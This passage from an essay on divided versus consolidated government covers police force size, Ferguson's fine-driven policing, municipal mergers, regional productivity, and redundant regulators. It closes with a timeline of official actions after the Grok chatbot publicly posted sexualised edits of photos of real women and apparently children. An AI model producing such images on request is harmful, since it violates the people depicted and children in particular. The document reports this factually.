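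Laboratory work and patrol have different costs. A laboratory needs expensive equipment and trained chemists even if it receives few samples, so each test gets cheaper as more departments share it. Samples can be transported, and chemists don't need local knowledge to test them. Patrol is mostly labour. A force that covers twice as many streets needs roughly twice as many officers, so growth saves little, and local knowledge helps officers answer calls. Elinor Ostrom's team suggested in 1977 that large forces also lose information between layers of management, but they were still planning the study that would test this explanation.

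As police forces grew, they seemed to put a smaller share of their officers on the street. Municipal forces of up to 10 officers assigned almost all of them to patrol, while forces of more than 150 assigned 56 per cent. At ten in the evening, a typical force of 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street, compared with an eighth in a typical force of more than 150. Small forces could concentrate on patrol only because a sheriff or state agency did the specialist work, which explains much of the difference. But large forces also had a smaller proportion of their patrol officers on the street.

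*Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), the project's summary report, found that forces of 5 to 10 officers typically had one patrol officer on the street for fewer than 2,400 residents, while forces of more than 150 had one for more than 4,200. The report warned that this did not show small departments were better at protecting people, because nobody had yet established what the extra patrols achieved.

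The agencies duplicated little of each other's work. Some small-town forces patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight and left the remaining hours to the county sheriff. State police often patrolled the freeways, while local police patrolled the other roads. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, many without a formal agreement. Most of this information came from the agencies themselves, which had some reason to describe their relations as good, although patrol schedules are harder to exaggerate than cooperation.

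Elinor Ostrom later reported that metropolitan areas got more output from the same resources when they had many producers of direct services but few producers of radio communications and laboratory analysis. The areas already had few producers of laboratory analysis. But about 70 per cent of agencies ran their own radio communications, although they often shared frequencies, according to the abstract of *Patterns of metropolitan policing*, the project's full report. Independent agencies had therefore not found the most efficient scale for every service. A small town had less reason to share a radio than a laboratory, because it could afford its own radio but could hardly afford its own laboratory.

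The study also suggests that the commissions were wrong to focus on small forces. Half of the patrol agencies had fewer than 10 full-time officers, but together these agencies employed only 5 per cent of the full-time officers in the 80 areas. Abolishing them would have changed little for the great majority of residents, whose police already came from medium-sized or large forces.

### What the surveys could miss

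The team surveyed residents because police records are a poor basis for comparison. Departments record crimes in different ways, and one that expects to be judged by its crime figures may change how it counts. Surveys avoid both problems, but residents see only part of what the police do. They can tell how quickly a patrol car arrived but know much less about whether detectives are solving murders, the kind of work large forces spent more on.

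A survey of residents also leaves out everyone else the police deal with. One of the two villages near Chicago had long been known as a speed trap, and until shortly before the study, traffic fines had paid for most of its policing. Many drivers on the national highway through the village presumably lived elsewhere, so they could not vote there and were not surveyed.

Matching also has limits, because two neighbourhoods with the same incomes and houses can attract people who want different things from their local government. In the comparisons between suburbs and city neighbourhoods, the small forces belonged to independent towns with their own elected officials, so the effect of size is impossible to separate from the effect of local control. A big city that opened more police stations might therefore not get the same results.

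The matched studies covered only five metropolitan areas, and the comparisons involved just six neighbourhoods in Indianapolis and five in Chicago. The survey of 80 areas left out metropolitan areas of more than 1.5 million people, where a merger would create the largest forces. Much of the research came from a group with a stake in the theory it was testing. The studies are strong evidence against the commissions' assumption that bigger forces serve neighbourhoods better, but weaker evidence that smaller forces do. The St. Louis results favour medium-sized forces as often as the smallest.

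### Ferguson and the price of small tax bases

Critics of small governments found their best case in St. Louis County, four decades after the St. Louis survey. On 9 August 2014 a police officer in the city of Ferguson killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old, and weeks of protest followed. Federal investigators then examined the city's police and municipal court. Ferguson had just over 21,000 people, not many more than the Indianapolis suburbs whose police had done so well.

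The Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) concluded that the city's law enforcement was focused on generating revenue. According to the department's summary of the findings (Department of Justice, 2015), Ferguson budgeted for sizeable increases in fines and fees each year, pressed police and court staff to deliver them, and monitored whether they did. For 2015 the city expected fines and fees to bring in $3.09 million of its $13.26 million total revenue, or 23 per cent, according to The Nation's *How Ferguson, Missouri, Uses Cops and the Courts*. A resident who failed to mow the lawn faced a fine of $77 to $102, compared with $5 in some other cities.

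These practices harmed Black residents most. The Department of Justice found that the practices both reflected and worsened racial bias, and that discriminatory intent was part of the reason for the unequal harm. A citywide average can hide this kind of harm, because a satisfied majority may outweigh the people who pay the fines.

Critics blamed the county's division into many small governments as well as the police. Brookings' *On Ferguson, fragmentation, and fiscal disparities* pointed out that Ferguson was one of 91 jurisdictions in the county, each with its own budget to balance. A large city that loses an employer can draw on taxes from its other districts, but a small one has to cut services, raise taxes on the people who remain or find money elsewhere. The number of jobs near Ferguson's residents fell by 14 per cent between 2000 and 2012, and local governments throughout the region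 had come to rely heavily on traffic fines and court fees.

Defenders of divided policing attribute its problems to higher levels of government. Elinor Ostrom's findings had encouraged community policing, in which officers work with residents to prevent crime, but later research found that it mostly failed when departments adopted it widely. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, attributed this failure to the interplay between federal, state and local agencies. In their view, it led local police to put federal priorities before those of residents, made them more like soldiers and eroded their partnerships with the community. Boettke, Palagashvili and Piano (2017), in *Federalism and the Police*, developed the argument into a theory of "fiscal attention", in which federal decisions alter the choices open to local police.

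The response to the Ferguson protests fits this account. Officers from the St. Louis County force patrolled the streets with military-grade equipment, and many people were surprised to learn that such equipment came from the federal government. Jordan's *Federalism, Democracy, and the Challenge of Ferguson* described the main programme, through which the Defense Department gives police equipment it doesn't need. More than 8,000 agencies had taken part since 1997, and the equipment was worth over $5 billion. The county police were also one of the large forces in the 1972 survey, so small size can't explain their conduct.

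Federal incentives explain the fines much less well. The money went into Ferguson's own budget, and city officials demanded more of it. The idea that police attend to whoever funds them still applies, but here the pressure was local. *Fiscal Equivalence*, an article in the same polycentric framework, starts from the principle that the people who benefit from local police and courts should pay for them, which ought to make officials accountable. But it concedes that a community can easily end up with too much law enforcement when its residents do not share the benefits equally.

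The reply by Boettke and colleagues answers the charge that small forces are bad at policing, but not the charge that boundaries can divide a region's tax base so unevenly that some governments come to depend on fining the people they police. Large cities can abuse fines too, but a poor small city has fewer other ways to raise money. Elinor Ostrom's surveys did not test for this danger, although the speed trap near Chicago was an early sign of it. Vincent Ostrom's conditions for efficient division don't rule it out either, since a police force can match the area it patrols and still lack an honest source of revenue.

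A narrower reform than a merger can also pool the tax base. Since 1971 Minnesota has required each municipality in the seven counties around Minneapolis and St. Paul to put 40 per cent of the growth in its commercial and industrial tax revenue into a regional pool, which pays out according to local need. Brookings cited a 2012 study that found nearly 80 per cent of the area's 186 municipalities would have had to raise taxes to maintain their services without the pool. The towns kept their own governments and police. The state legislature had to impose the arrangement because a rich suburb has little reason to join such a pool voluntarily.

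Sharing money would not by itself have stopped the discrimination in Ferguson, because that required outside intervention. Federal judges restricted police tactics against protesters in late 2014, and the Justice Department documented the city's practices in March 2015. By then, officials had been pressing the police to raise revenue since at least 2010.

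## What happened when cities and municipalities merged

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police forces that already existed, so they could not show what happens to a place when its governments merge. Studies of mergers can compare the same place before and after. But the place might have changed anyway, so the value of each study depends on how well the researchers estimated what would have happened without the merger.

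### American cities and counties

A full merger in the United States usually joins a county with the cities inside it. Such mergers are rare. Voters have approved only about 15 per cent of proposals. There had been about 40 mergers in all when Suzanne Leland and Kurt Thurmaier summarised their research in the UNC Charlotte Urban Institute's *City-county consolidation*. They and the colleagues who wrote the case studies paired nine merged governments with nine similar ones that had not merged, and examined data from the ten years before and the ten years after each merger.

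Most of the merged governments did better at economic development than the governments they were paired with. Efficiency improved in about half of them, where spending grew more slowly, especially on some core functions. Leland and Thurmaier remarked that a 50-50 chance of greater efficiency was hardly a compelling reason to vote for a merger. In seven of the nine places, campaigners had kept nearly all their other promises. The exceptions were Butte-Silver Bow in Montana, where they had promised a fundamental change of leadership, and Carson City in Nevada, where the merger made little noticeable difference.

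The finding on development is open to doubt because of how mergers happen. In earlier work on referendums, Leland and Thurmaier found that campaigns succeed when local leaders, largely guided and funded by business, set out an economic vision and persuade voters that the existing governments can't deliver it. A county with such leaders might well grow faster than its neighbours whether or not it merges. Comparing it with a similar county corrects for this only if the other county's business leaders are equally ambitious and well organised.

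Hall, Matti and Zhou (2017), in *The Economic Impact of City-County Consolidations*, used a more careful comparison called a synthetic control. Researchers take a weighted average of several unmerged places, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the merged place in the years before its merger. They treat any later gap between the two as the merger's effect.

The three economists applied this method to three American mergers and looked at income per head, population and employment. They found that merging did not reliably bring growth and sometimes did harm, with effects that varied by county, measure and years since the merger. Mergers could also speed up the decline of rural populations relative to urban ones. The results held up in placebo tests, which treat an unmerged place as if it had merged and check whether a similar gap appears by chance. They also held when the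 comparison included only counties where earlier merger attempts had failed. That check partly answers the objection about ambitious leaders, since those counties had merger campaigns too, although a losing campaign may have had weaker leaders than a winning one.

Leland and Thurmaier wrote that consolidation "can" improve development, and Hall and colleagues wrote that it does not guarantee improvement. Both statements can be true, but only the first would lead a voter to expect growth from a merger. The second study has the better comparison, while the first covers three times as many mergers. The three cases in the second study are enough to refute a promise of growth, but neither sample is large enough to show how much growth an average merger brings.

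Evidence on cost is a little more settled. In the studies reviewed in *Special Districts*, city-county mergers had little effect on spending per head, but mergers of ordinary municipalities often reduced administrative spending. This may be because neighbouring municipalities do the same jobs and need only one administration after they merge, while a city and a county do partly different jobs, so merging them doesn't necessarily mean that either job is done on a larger scale.

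### Denmark's compulsory mergers

Municipalities that choose to merge are not representative of municipalities in general. One council may merge because it is in financial trouble, and another because it wants better services and is willing to pay for them. A researcher could therefore mistake a cause of the merger for an effect. In *Size, Democracy, and the Economic Costs of Running the Political System*, Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew (2014) thought this might explain why decades of research had not clearly established how size affects cost. Elinor Ostrom reviewed 13 American studies in 1972 and found no association between size and cost. A 1995 review of 17 British studies found that unit costs rose with size, and a 2002 review of 32 British, American and Australian studies was inconclusive.

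Denmark offered a cleaner test because its national government imposed the mergers. Before 2002, hardly anyone was discussing compulsory mergers. The government then appointed a commission, which recommended them in 2004, and within six months a majority in parliament had agreed on a plan. Municipalities with fewer than 20,000 people had to merge with neighbours into new ones of about 30,000. A small municipality could avoid merging only by agreeing to cooperate with a larger neighbour on services. The reform took effect in 2007, combining 239 municipalities into 66 and leaving another 32 unchanged.

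The researchers could therefore use the 32 unmerged municipalities as a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. They calculate how much costs changed in the merged municipalities and subtract the change in the unmerged ones over the same years. For example, if costs per resident fell by €10 in the first group and rose by €5 in the second, the estimated saving would be €15. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed costs equally in both groups. This was useful in Denmark because the same reform also moved some tasks between levels of government.

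The method assumes that costs in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the mergers. That is more believable when mergers are required by national law than when each council decides for itself. Still, the law applied to small municipalities rather than a random selection, and they had some choice of partners.

Blom-Hansen and his co-authors found that mergers considerably reduced administrative costs per resident. Costs fell because a merged municipality needs only one mayor, one council and one central office. But administration accounted for only about €4 billion of the roughly €58 billion that Danish municipalities spent in 2010. Most of the money went on welfare services such as schools, child care and care for the elderly. Cutting administrative costs by a tenth would have reduced total spending by less than 1 per cent.

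The rest of the budget depends less on the size of the municipality than on the size of each school or nursing home. A small school is expensive per pupil because the cost of heating and teachers is spread over few pupils. If two municipalities merge and keep all their schools open, the schools stay the same size and cost as much to run as before. The new council could close some of them, but councils can close small schools without a merger.

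The same researchers, with Daniel Treisman, then extended the analysis to the other services. *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues, 2016) found no net effect. Worse results in some areas offset savings in others, and for most services municipality size made no difference. The mergers also had significant transition costs.

Merging could still have been worthwhile if the new municipalities had provided better services for the same money. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew (2021), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Effectiveness*, tested this for public schools and found that municipal size had no systematic effect on school performance. Schools are only one service, though a large one, and comparable measures of quality are scarce for most others.

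The reform did change how councils used land. The merged areas had been permitting more new housing than the unmerged ones, but they gradually lost that lead, and by the later 2010s the reform appeared to have cut the housing they permitted by roughly half. This is probably because the small municipalities had less stable revenue and more rivals nearby than the larger ones that replaced them, so they had to work harder to attract new taxpayers. Ferguson also lacked steady revenue, so the Danish result suggests that mergers can ease the problem of small tax bases but weaken the useful incentive to attract taxpayers.

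The Danish findings on cost have a parallel in regulation. A country that merged five AI regulators might save the cost of four head offices, but testing a model would take as many skilled people as before, unless the five had been repeating each other's tests.

### The rush to spend before a merger

Municipalities that expect to merge have a reason to spend money while they still can. Suppose a town of 5,000 people is about to join a city of 45,000. The town would like a sports hall that costs €5 million but is worth only €1 million to its residents, so its council normally wouldn't build it. If the town borrows the money just before the merger, all 50,000 residents of the new municipality will repay the loan. The town's own residents will pay €500,000, a tenth of the cost, for a hall worth €1 million to them.

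In general, a town with a share *s* of the merged population gains from any project that benefits it by more than *s* times the project's cost. The smaller the town's share, the worse the projects it can gain from. The city has the same incentive, but it is much weaker because the city will pay nine tenths of whatever it borrows. Economists call this a common-pool problem because each partner draws on a fund that all of them must refill.

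Szmigiel-Rawska and Swianiewicz (2020), in *Why some local governments choose not to free-ride when undergoing boundary reform*, reviewed existing research and reported that councils' free-riding before mergers had appeared in every case investigated. They then used synthetic controls to study capital spending and debt before two voluntary mergers in Poland, which they presented as exceptions. Councils that have chosen each other may be less inclined to exploit each other, but two cases are too few to confirm this.

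The rush to spend also makes mergers harder to evaluate. If councils overspend in their last year, spending will fall afterwards even if the merger saves nothing. A researcher who uses that year as the baseline will wrongly attribute the fall to the merger. Danish councils had time for such a rush, since parliament approved the reform in 2005 and it took effect in 2007. Comparing several years before a merger with several years after reduces this problem, although any debt from the rush remains.

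Denmark's result was not unique. A systematic review covered 31 quasi-experimental studies from 14 countries, which, like the Danish study, used a comparison group in place of random assignment. It found strong evidence of the rush to spend. The only clearly confirmed benefit was lower administrative spending. Larger municipalities did not provide other services more cheaply, and the remaining results followed no clear pattern.

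Zheng, Sun and De Witte (2026) reached similar conclusions from a wider body of research in *Do Municipal Amalgamations Work?* They found that mergers often fail to deliver economies of scale and have limited effects on public services. They also noted that most researchers study the merged municipality as a whole, but the few who look at the places inside it find that smaller areas lose political representation. A merger that leaves total spending unchanged can still make some residents worse off, because a village that once had its own council now elects a small part of a larger one.

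Losses of this kind also occur outside democracies. Chinese cities have absorbed neighbouring counties and turned them into urban districts under their direct control. *The Price of Losing Autonomy* (He, 2024) followed a large set of counties over time and found that those absorbed generally had worse economic prospects afterwards.

Some results are more favourable. Zheng and colleagues reported that in transitional economies, a group that includes China, mergers had improved environmental governance but had mixed economic results. The environmental improvement is what we would expect from the 1961 argument about spillovers. In Italy, mergers involving 197 municipalities substantially raised their scores on an index of administrative quality, mainly because the quality of local politicians improved and their economic position became stronger.

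Mergers can also damage citizens' trust in local politics and their confidence that they can take part in it. Kjær and Houlberg, in *Democratic recovery after municipal reforms*, argue that this damage does not last, though researchers had attributed it to living in a larger municipality. If Kjær and Houlberg are right, the damage is a one-time effect of the upheaval and is little help in deciding how large a municipality should be.

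### Productivity in divided metropolitan areas

The best-known evidence against divided government concerns wages and comes from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and their co-authors. *What Makes Cities More Productive?* (Ahrend, Farchy and colleagues, 2015) compared 430 urban areas in Germany, Mexico, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used commuting patterns to define each area as a densely populated centre plus every surrounding municipality that sent at least 15 per cent of its workers there.

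The researchers first used the wages of more than two million people to calculate how much wages in each area differed from those elsewhere in the same country, after allowing for workers' age, sex, education, occupation and part-time status. They treated this difference as a measure of productivity, reasoning that employers would leave a high-wage city if its workers did not produce more. They then tested whether the difference was related to the number of municipalities in the area, holding population density and land area constant.

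The researchers reported that an area with twice as many municipalities was about 3.2 per cent less productive. For areas of more than 500,000 people, they could also account for metropolitan bodies, which coordinate matters such as transport and planning across municipal boundaries. Doubling the number of municipalities was associated with about 6 per cent lower productivity in areas without such a body, and that difference was nearly halved in areas that had one.

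These percentages come from a common approximation that overstates the effect of a doubling, as the researchers acknowledged in a footnote. The table converts their main estimates into exact figures.

| Urban areas | Lower productivity with twice as many municipalities, as reported | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| All 430 areas | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Over 500,000 people, no metropolitan body | About 6% | 3.9–4.5% |
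| Over 500,000 people, with a metropolitan body | 2.5–3% | 1.8–2.1% |

Even 2 per cent of a large city's output is a lot of money, but the result is only a correlation. Nobody divided these areas as an experiment, and the events that left a region with many small municipalities may also have made it poorer. Ahrend and colleagues counted municipalities in 2001 and measured wages from 2005 to 2007, so the later wages can't have affected the count, but older causes could have affected both. Economists often address this problem by finding an outside factor that changed the boundaries but could not have affected wages in any other way. Ahrend and colleagues had no such factor for all five countries.

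The result also depends partly on Mexico. When the researchers left Mexico out, the estimate for large areas without a metropolitan body fell to 3.2 per cent on their scale. It stayed between 5 and 8 per cent when they left out any other single country. Mexican mayors served three-year terms and could not stand for immediate re-election, and many civil servants left with them, so neighbouring municipalities had trouble sustaining cooperation. Dividing authority may do more damage where governments change too often to cooperate.

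For the United States, the researchers counted counties instead of municipalities, so their result provides little evidence about the many suburbs and special districts inside one county, the main subject of the dispute between the Ostroms and the metropolitan reformers. Earlier American studies mostly found that divided areas grew faster, while European studies mostly found the opposite.

The finding about metropolitan bodies is weaker still. It almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences in local industry, although they warned that 140 areas were too few to support so many variables. Their main estimates also imply that having a metropolitan body is associated with higher productivity only in areas with more than about 13 municipalities, and with lower productivity in areas with fewer. That makes some sense, since a few mayors can coordinate without a special body,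 but it doesn't show that every metropolitan area needs one.

Specific examples make the result more believable. Some of Vienna's metro lines stop at the city boundary, although the areas beyond it are densely populated. In Chicago, divided authority contributed to poorly connected public transport and too little investment in it. OECD researchers reported in VoxEU that satisfaction with public transport was 14 percentage points higher in metropolitan areas with a dedicated transport authority. Air pollution was lower in areas with a metropolitan body. These are also correlations, but they concern the services that a divided region would probably find hardest to run.

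The OECD's later paper *A comprehensive approach to understanding urban productivity effects of local governments* covers European urban areas from 2003 to 2014 and separates the number of local governments from the power they hold. On average, productivity was lower in more decentralised countries. But local autonomy was associated with higher productivity where government quality was high and the urban area was not divided among many municipalities. Giving cities more power may therefore work better when each city is not split into many governments.

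### Why both sets of findings can be true

Merging municipalities saves nothing overall, yet dividing a region among many of them goes with lower wages. Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. The Danish researchers measured municipal spending and school performance, while the OECD researchers measured workers' earnings across a whole region. A school place may cost the same whether a region has one council or fifty. But if a metro line stops at a boundary, commuters spend longer travelling and employers can hire only from a smaller area. A study of council spending would miss these effects because they don't appear in any council's budget.

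Most mergers also leave regional problems unsolved. Merging two small towns may save the cost of a mayor, but it does not put the region's trains under one authority. OECD researchers noted in VoxEU that countries that merge municipalities rarely aim to unite large metropolitan areas. None of the OECD's 275 metropolitan areas with more than 500,000 people has a single local government, and the area around Paris has 1,375 municipalities.

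The police studies instead measured how residents fared with the force that patrolled their streets. A suburb can have a responsive police force and a badly planned railway. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren expected this in 1961, when they assigned mass transit to large governments and playgrounds to small ones. Compulsory mergers provide a fairly strong test of whether larger municipalities are cheaper to run, and mostly they are not. The evidence that division harms regional coordination is weaker because it is only correlational, although it points to problems such as transport and air pollution, where one town's decisions affect its neighbours.

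## Several regulators as backups for one another

The studies of merged cities measured costs and services in ordinary years. They did not examine what happens when the body in charge makes a serious mistake, which is when a second body might be most useful. Engineers call this kind of backup "redundancy". Among regulators, it means more than one body can catch the same failure.

The political scientist Martin Landau brought the idea to public administration. He opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing he had lived through. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are full of backups.

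Administrative reformers wanted each government agency to do its own task, with no other agency duplicating it. Such an organisation works only if every part works. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time.

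Landau took his remedy from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that enough spare parts can make a system more reliable than any part in it. In Landau's words, it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". The political scientist Jonathan Bendor illustrated this with car brakes in a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street. If a braking circuit fails one time in 10, two independent circuits both fail one time in 100, and three all fail one time in 1,000. Each extra circuit costs the same but cuts the remaining risk of total brake failure by nine tenths.

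A second body can also reveal errors that the first hasn't noticed. The American military used to pay an average of more than $400 million for a rocket launch. As Acquisition Talk points out, nobody knew that a launch could cost less than $100 million until SpaceX built a competing rocket.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose three regulators examine AI models before release, and any one of them can block a release. Each misses a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30 per cent for a single regulator.

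Now suppose that something, such as misleading data from the company, makes all three miss the danger in 20 per cent of cases. Each overseer still misses 30 per cent of dangers overall, so each must miss 12.5 per cent of the remaining cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). The chance that all three miss a danger is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20 per cent. Each overseer is as good as before, but together they let through more than seven times as many dangerous models. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot would not bring the chance that all of them miss a danger below 20 per cent.

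Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables both a part and its backup. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after two rubber O-rings failed in a rocket joint. The second was a backup for the first, but the cold that morning had stiffened both. Engineers have also calculated that a shared cause is far more likely than coincidence to disable all the channels of a nuclear plant's protection system.

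### Who may stop a product

Extra regulators also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe products and any one of them can block a release, the three together block 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent, of safe products. A rule that requires more than one objection blocks fewer safe products but also fewer dangerous ones. The table compares the rules, using the same invented error rates and assuming that errors are independent.

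| Rule | Dangerous products released | Safe products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three may stop a product | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree to stop it | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 65.7% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three overseers to agree does better in both columns than relying on one. Choosing between that rule and giving each overseer a veto is harder. Suppose 1,000 products come up for release and 10 of them are dangerous. If each overseer has a veto, on average 0.3 dangerous products get through and 141 safe ones are blocked. If two must agree, on average 2.2 dangerous products get through and 7 safe ones are blocked. Vetoes therefore stop about 1.9 more dangerous products but block 134 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous product does more than about 71 times as much harm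 as blocking a safe one.

A shared blind spot weakens the case for vetoes. With the 20 per cent common cause, the veto rule lets through 20.2 per cent of dangerous products and the two-of-three rule 23.4 per cent. The vetoes prevent only 0.3 dangerous releases for the same 134 blocked products, so the break-even ratio rises from 71 to about 400. A model that helps someone spread a deadly disease could easily exceed both figures, but a faulty homework tutor would hardly reach either. Vetoes also become more attractive if they only delay a product while others take a second look.

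Landau had concentrated on failures to perform. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended his theory to cover both kinds of error, going ahead when one should stop and stopping when one should go ahead, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks*, compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration's handling of new AIDS drugs. Politicians told both agencies to avoid accidents without holding up progress. Patients could die if an AIDS drug was wrongly refused as well as if it was wrongly approved, so adding vetoes was not automatically the cautious choice.

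NASA's history also shows how an organisation can lose its backups. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) reports that during the Apollo programme, a unit outside the normal chain of command independently reviewed every critical decision, including each launch. NASA also developed alternative designs in parallel. For the shuttle, it dropped much of this to control costs. The day before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, asked for a postponement because of the O-rings, but their warning never reached the official who made the final decision.

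Landau and Chisholm blamed the accident on NASA's pursuit of efficiency. But Apollo's backups did not prevent the fire that killed three astronauts in 1967, and one disaster is not enough evidence to determine how much each cut mattered. Landau and Chisholm did not want to duplicate everything, and recommended looking for government functions as vital as navigation is to a Boeing 747, which has three inertial navigation systems because losing navigation could bring down the aircraft.

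### Two transit agencies in one region

The San Francisco Bay Area offers evidence that public agencies can back each other up. The rail district BART and the bus agency AC Transit carried passengers over much of the same territory, though nobody had designed them as backups. The third volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, a history of the region's transport politics, describes their creation in the 1950s as the contingent outcome of a regional movement for better transit.

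*Redundancy in Public Transit* (Bendor, 1980), a later volume of the same project, found that the combined system was more reliable than either agency alone. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and mechanical trouble and labour disputes interrupted the trains. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, a failure at one did not spread to the other.

Bendor compared them with Washington, D.C., where one organisation ran both buses and trains. The system proved more reliable than he had expected, largely because its engineers had chosen conservative technology. Good design can therefore partly substitute for a backup. But the managers gave too little attention to their ageing buses, which is a risk whenever one organisation has two jobs and prefers one of them.

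The region faced a harder test in 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. According to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy*, drivers took other bridges and many commuters switched to BART, whose tunnel under the bay had "huge and underused capacity". That capacity might have seemed wasteful before the earthquake. A regulator also needs spare capacity to take on a case that another has dropped.

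Commuters can see that the bridge is closed and have every reason to find another route, whereas a second regulator has to notice that the first has failed and then decide to act.

### Backups that rely on each other

Unlike a car's backup brake circuits, officials may work less hard when others share their job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a politician chooses how many agencies to give the same task. The agencies may disagree with the politician's aims, and they choose their own policies or how hard to work. In this model, several agencies can achieve less than one, because each leaves the effort to the others.

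Redundancy is most useful in Ting's model when none of the agencies shares the politician's aims. It helps less if even one agency's aims are close to the politician's, and it may be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. A legislature therefore has more reason to appoint a second AI regulator if it distrusts the first and can't easily replace it.

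The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a similar warning about nuclear security after the United States rushed to add guards following the attacks of 11 September 2001. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways more guards could reduce security. A single cause may disable all the guards, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect colleagues to do the job. And managers who feel safer may take more risks.

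Sagan illustrated what shirking could do with an example in which one guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60 per cent effective each and 84 per cent effective together, since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Five guards together are only 56 per cent effective, and six are completely ineffective.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness. If each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, five guards reach a combined effectiveness of about 92 per cent, which declines only slowly as more are added. If the multiplier is 0.95, combined effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No public data showed which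 multiplier was closer to the truth.

Bunn also suggested that having more guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stand and fight. A small regulator may likewise find it easier to confront a rich company when other regulators are doing the same. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three warnings, including the one about common causes. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it cannot replace the missing data.

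Backups can also create dangers. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Extra AI evaluators could add risk too, because each one that holds a copy of a powerful model, or detailed material for testing its knowledge of biological weapons, is another place from which these could leak. Backups can also raise costs for companies. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues linked redundancy among Chinese agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors.

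### Britain's single financial regulator

Britain tried the opposite arrangement for finance. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and securities firms, taking over the work of nine earlier regulators. The Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for the stability of the financial system, but only the FSA routinely supervised individual banks.

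The mortgage lender Northern Rock relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and when that dried up in 2007, its customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century. Internal auditors at its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), found in 2008 that supervisors had kept poor records and had planned to let three years pass between full assessments of the bank. In 2011, after examining the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA conceded that it had paid more attention to how firms treated their customers and too little to banks' capital and access to cash. Politicians had also pressed it to keep supervision light, and there was no second supervisor with other priorities to object.

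In April 2013 the government divided the FSA's work. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, now checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees markets and how these firms treat their customers. This gave each task its own staff, so neither could crowd out the other as easily. But the split mainly created specialists rather than backups, since usually only one authority does each task.

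The United States entered the same crisis with several bank regulators and did no better. Its regulators relied on the same credit ratings and on banks' own estimates of risk, and few of them expected house prices to fall nationwide. Canada had one main supervisor of banks' soundness, and none of its large banks failed. The number of regulators therefore explains little about which countries suffered.

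Washington Mutual, a U.S. savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, had a formal backup regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was its main supervisor, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the deposits, could examine it too. When FDIC staff became worried and asked for more access, the OTS resisted. The OTS also rejected the FDIC's lower rating of the bank until days before the bank failed in September 2008. A backup regulator is not independent if it needs the main regulator's cooperation to see the evidence.

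### The sexualised images from Grok

The clearest test of backup regulators in AI so far involves Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked it to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear nearly undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

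| Date in 2026 | Authority | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry | Gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful material and report back |
| 2 January | French ministers | Reported the images to prosecutors, who were already investigating X |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
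| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, followed two days later by a demand to stop |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |

X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user. It also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

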